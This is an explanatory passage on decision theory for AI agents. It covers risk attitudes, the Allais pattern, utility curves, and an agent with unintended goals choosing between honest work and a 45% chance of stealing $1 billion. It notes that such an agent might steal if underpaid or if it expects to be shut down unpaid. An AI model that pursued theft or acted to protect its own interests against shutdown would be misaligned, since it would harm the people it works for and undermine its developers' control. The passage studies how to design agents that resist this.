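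Training can also teach a model to prefer certainty. If a human rater gives the model 0 for an ordinary failure but −5 for a failure after it turned down a safe option, B now earns 0.99 on average and A still earns 1, so the model learns to choose A. D still earns more than C, because neither is safe and the penalty doesn't apply. The model shows the Allais pattern in its choices over money because it is maximising its expected reward. A rater who dislikes reckless mistakes could cause this without intending to. A developer could also do it deliberately, by training a model to improve the average of its worst 10% of results. By that measure A scores 1 and B only 0.9.

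Competition for resources can favour caution without favouring a special value for certainty. Suppose agents repeatedly stake all their wealth on a fair coin flip that adds 50% on heads and takes away 40% on tails. The average gain is 5% per round, but one head and one tail leave an agent with 1.5 · 0.6 = 0.9 of what it had. After many rounds, a few agents are very rich and nearly all the others are ruined. Agents that decline the bet are far more likely to survive. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth also declines, and it satisfies every axiom.

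### Agents that prefer a modest sure gain

A developer might want an AI agent to be cautious about large gains for itself. Suppose an agent has goals that its developers did not intend and could use money to pursue them. It can do honest work for $1 million, or try to steal $1 billion with a 45% chance of success and get nothing if it fails. An agent that values every dollar equally will try to steal. There are several ways to make it prefer the honest work, only some of which involve valuing certainty.

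The table compares four agents. The second has a curved utility function, u(x) = x/(x + $1 million), which never exceeds 1. The other three value money in proportion to its amount, but the third adds a bonus of $500 million to anything guaranteed, and the fourth raises probabilities to the ninth power.

| Agent | $1 million for sure | 99% chance of $1 million | 45% chance of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
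| Values every dollar equally | $1 million | $0.99 million | $450 million |
| Curved utility | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.450 |
| Certainty bonus | $501 million | $0.99 million | $450 million |
| Ninth power of the chances | $1 million | $0.91 million | $0.76 million |

The bonus works only if payment is completely certain. If there is even a 1% chance that the developer will break its promise or go bankrupt, the agent prefers to steal, and no developer can honestly promise an AI agent that there is no risk. The fourth agent stays honest in both cases, but it violates independence. It may therefore pay to avoid useful information, which is undesirable in a machine that makes decisions for people.

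The agent with the curved utility function also stays honest in both cases, and it breaks no axiom. It turns down the theft because a billion dollars is worth less than twice as much to it as a million. Money pumps that exploit violations of independence don't work on it, so the coherence argument gives no reason to expect it to lose its caution as it becomes more capable.

Rabin's theorem links caution about small bets to extreme caution about large ones. This is less of a problem for AI agents than for theories of human behaviour. It would be absurd for a person to refuse a bet however large the prize, but a developer might want an agent that would refuse it.

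The utility curve still has to suit the offer. With the function in the table, the agent will steal if honest work pays less than about $817,000, or if it expects to be shut down without being paid. The developer must also ensure that the agent isn't this cautious when it works for other people, because an agent that applied the same curve to a company's profits would turn down excellent investments.

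A developer could give the agent preferences about its own actions instead of making it cautious. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) points out that a utility function can depend on the whole trajectory, including what the agent did, and not only on the resources it ends up with. It argues that in finance, for example, agents with preferences over actions could in theory be arbitrarily competitive with an agent that cares only about profit. A trader that wants profit but will not deceive anyone gives up only the profit that depends on deception. Such an agent needs no special attitude to risk, since it would refuse to steal the billion even if success were guaranteed.
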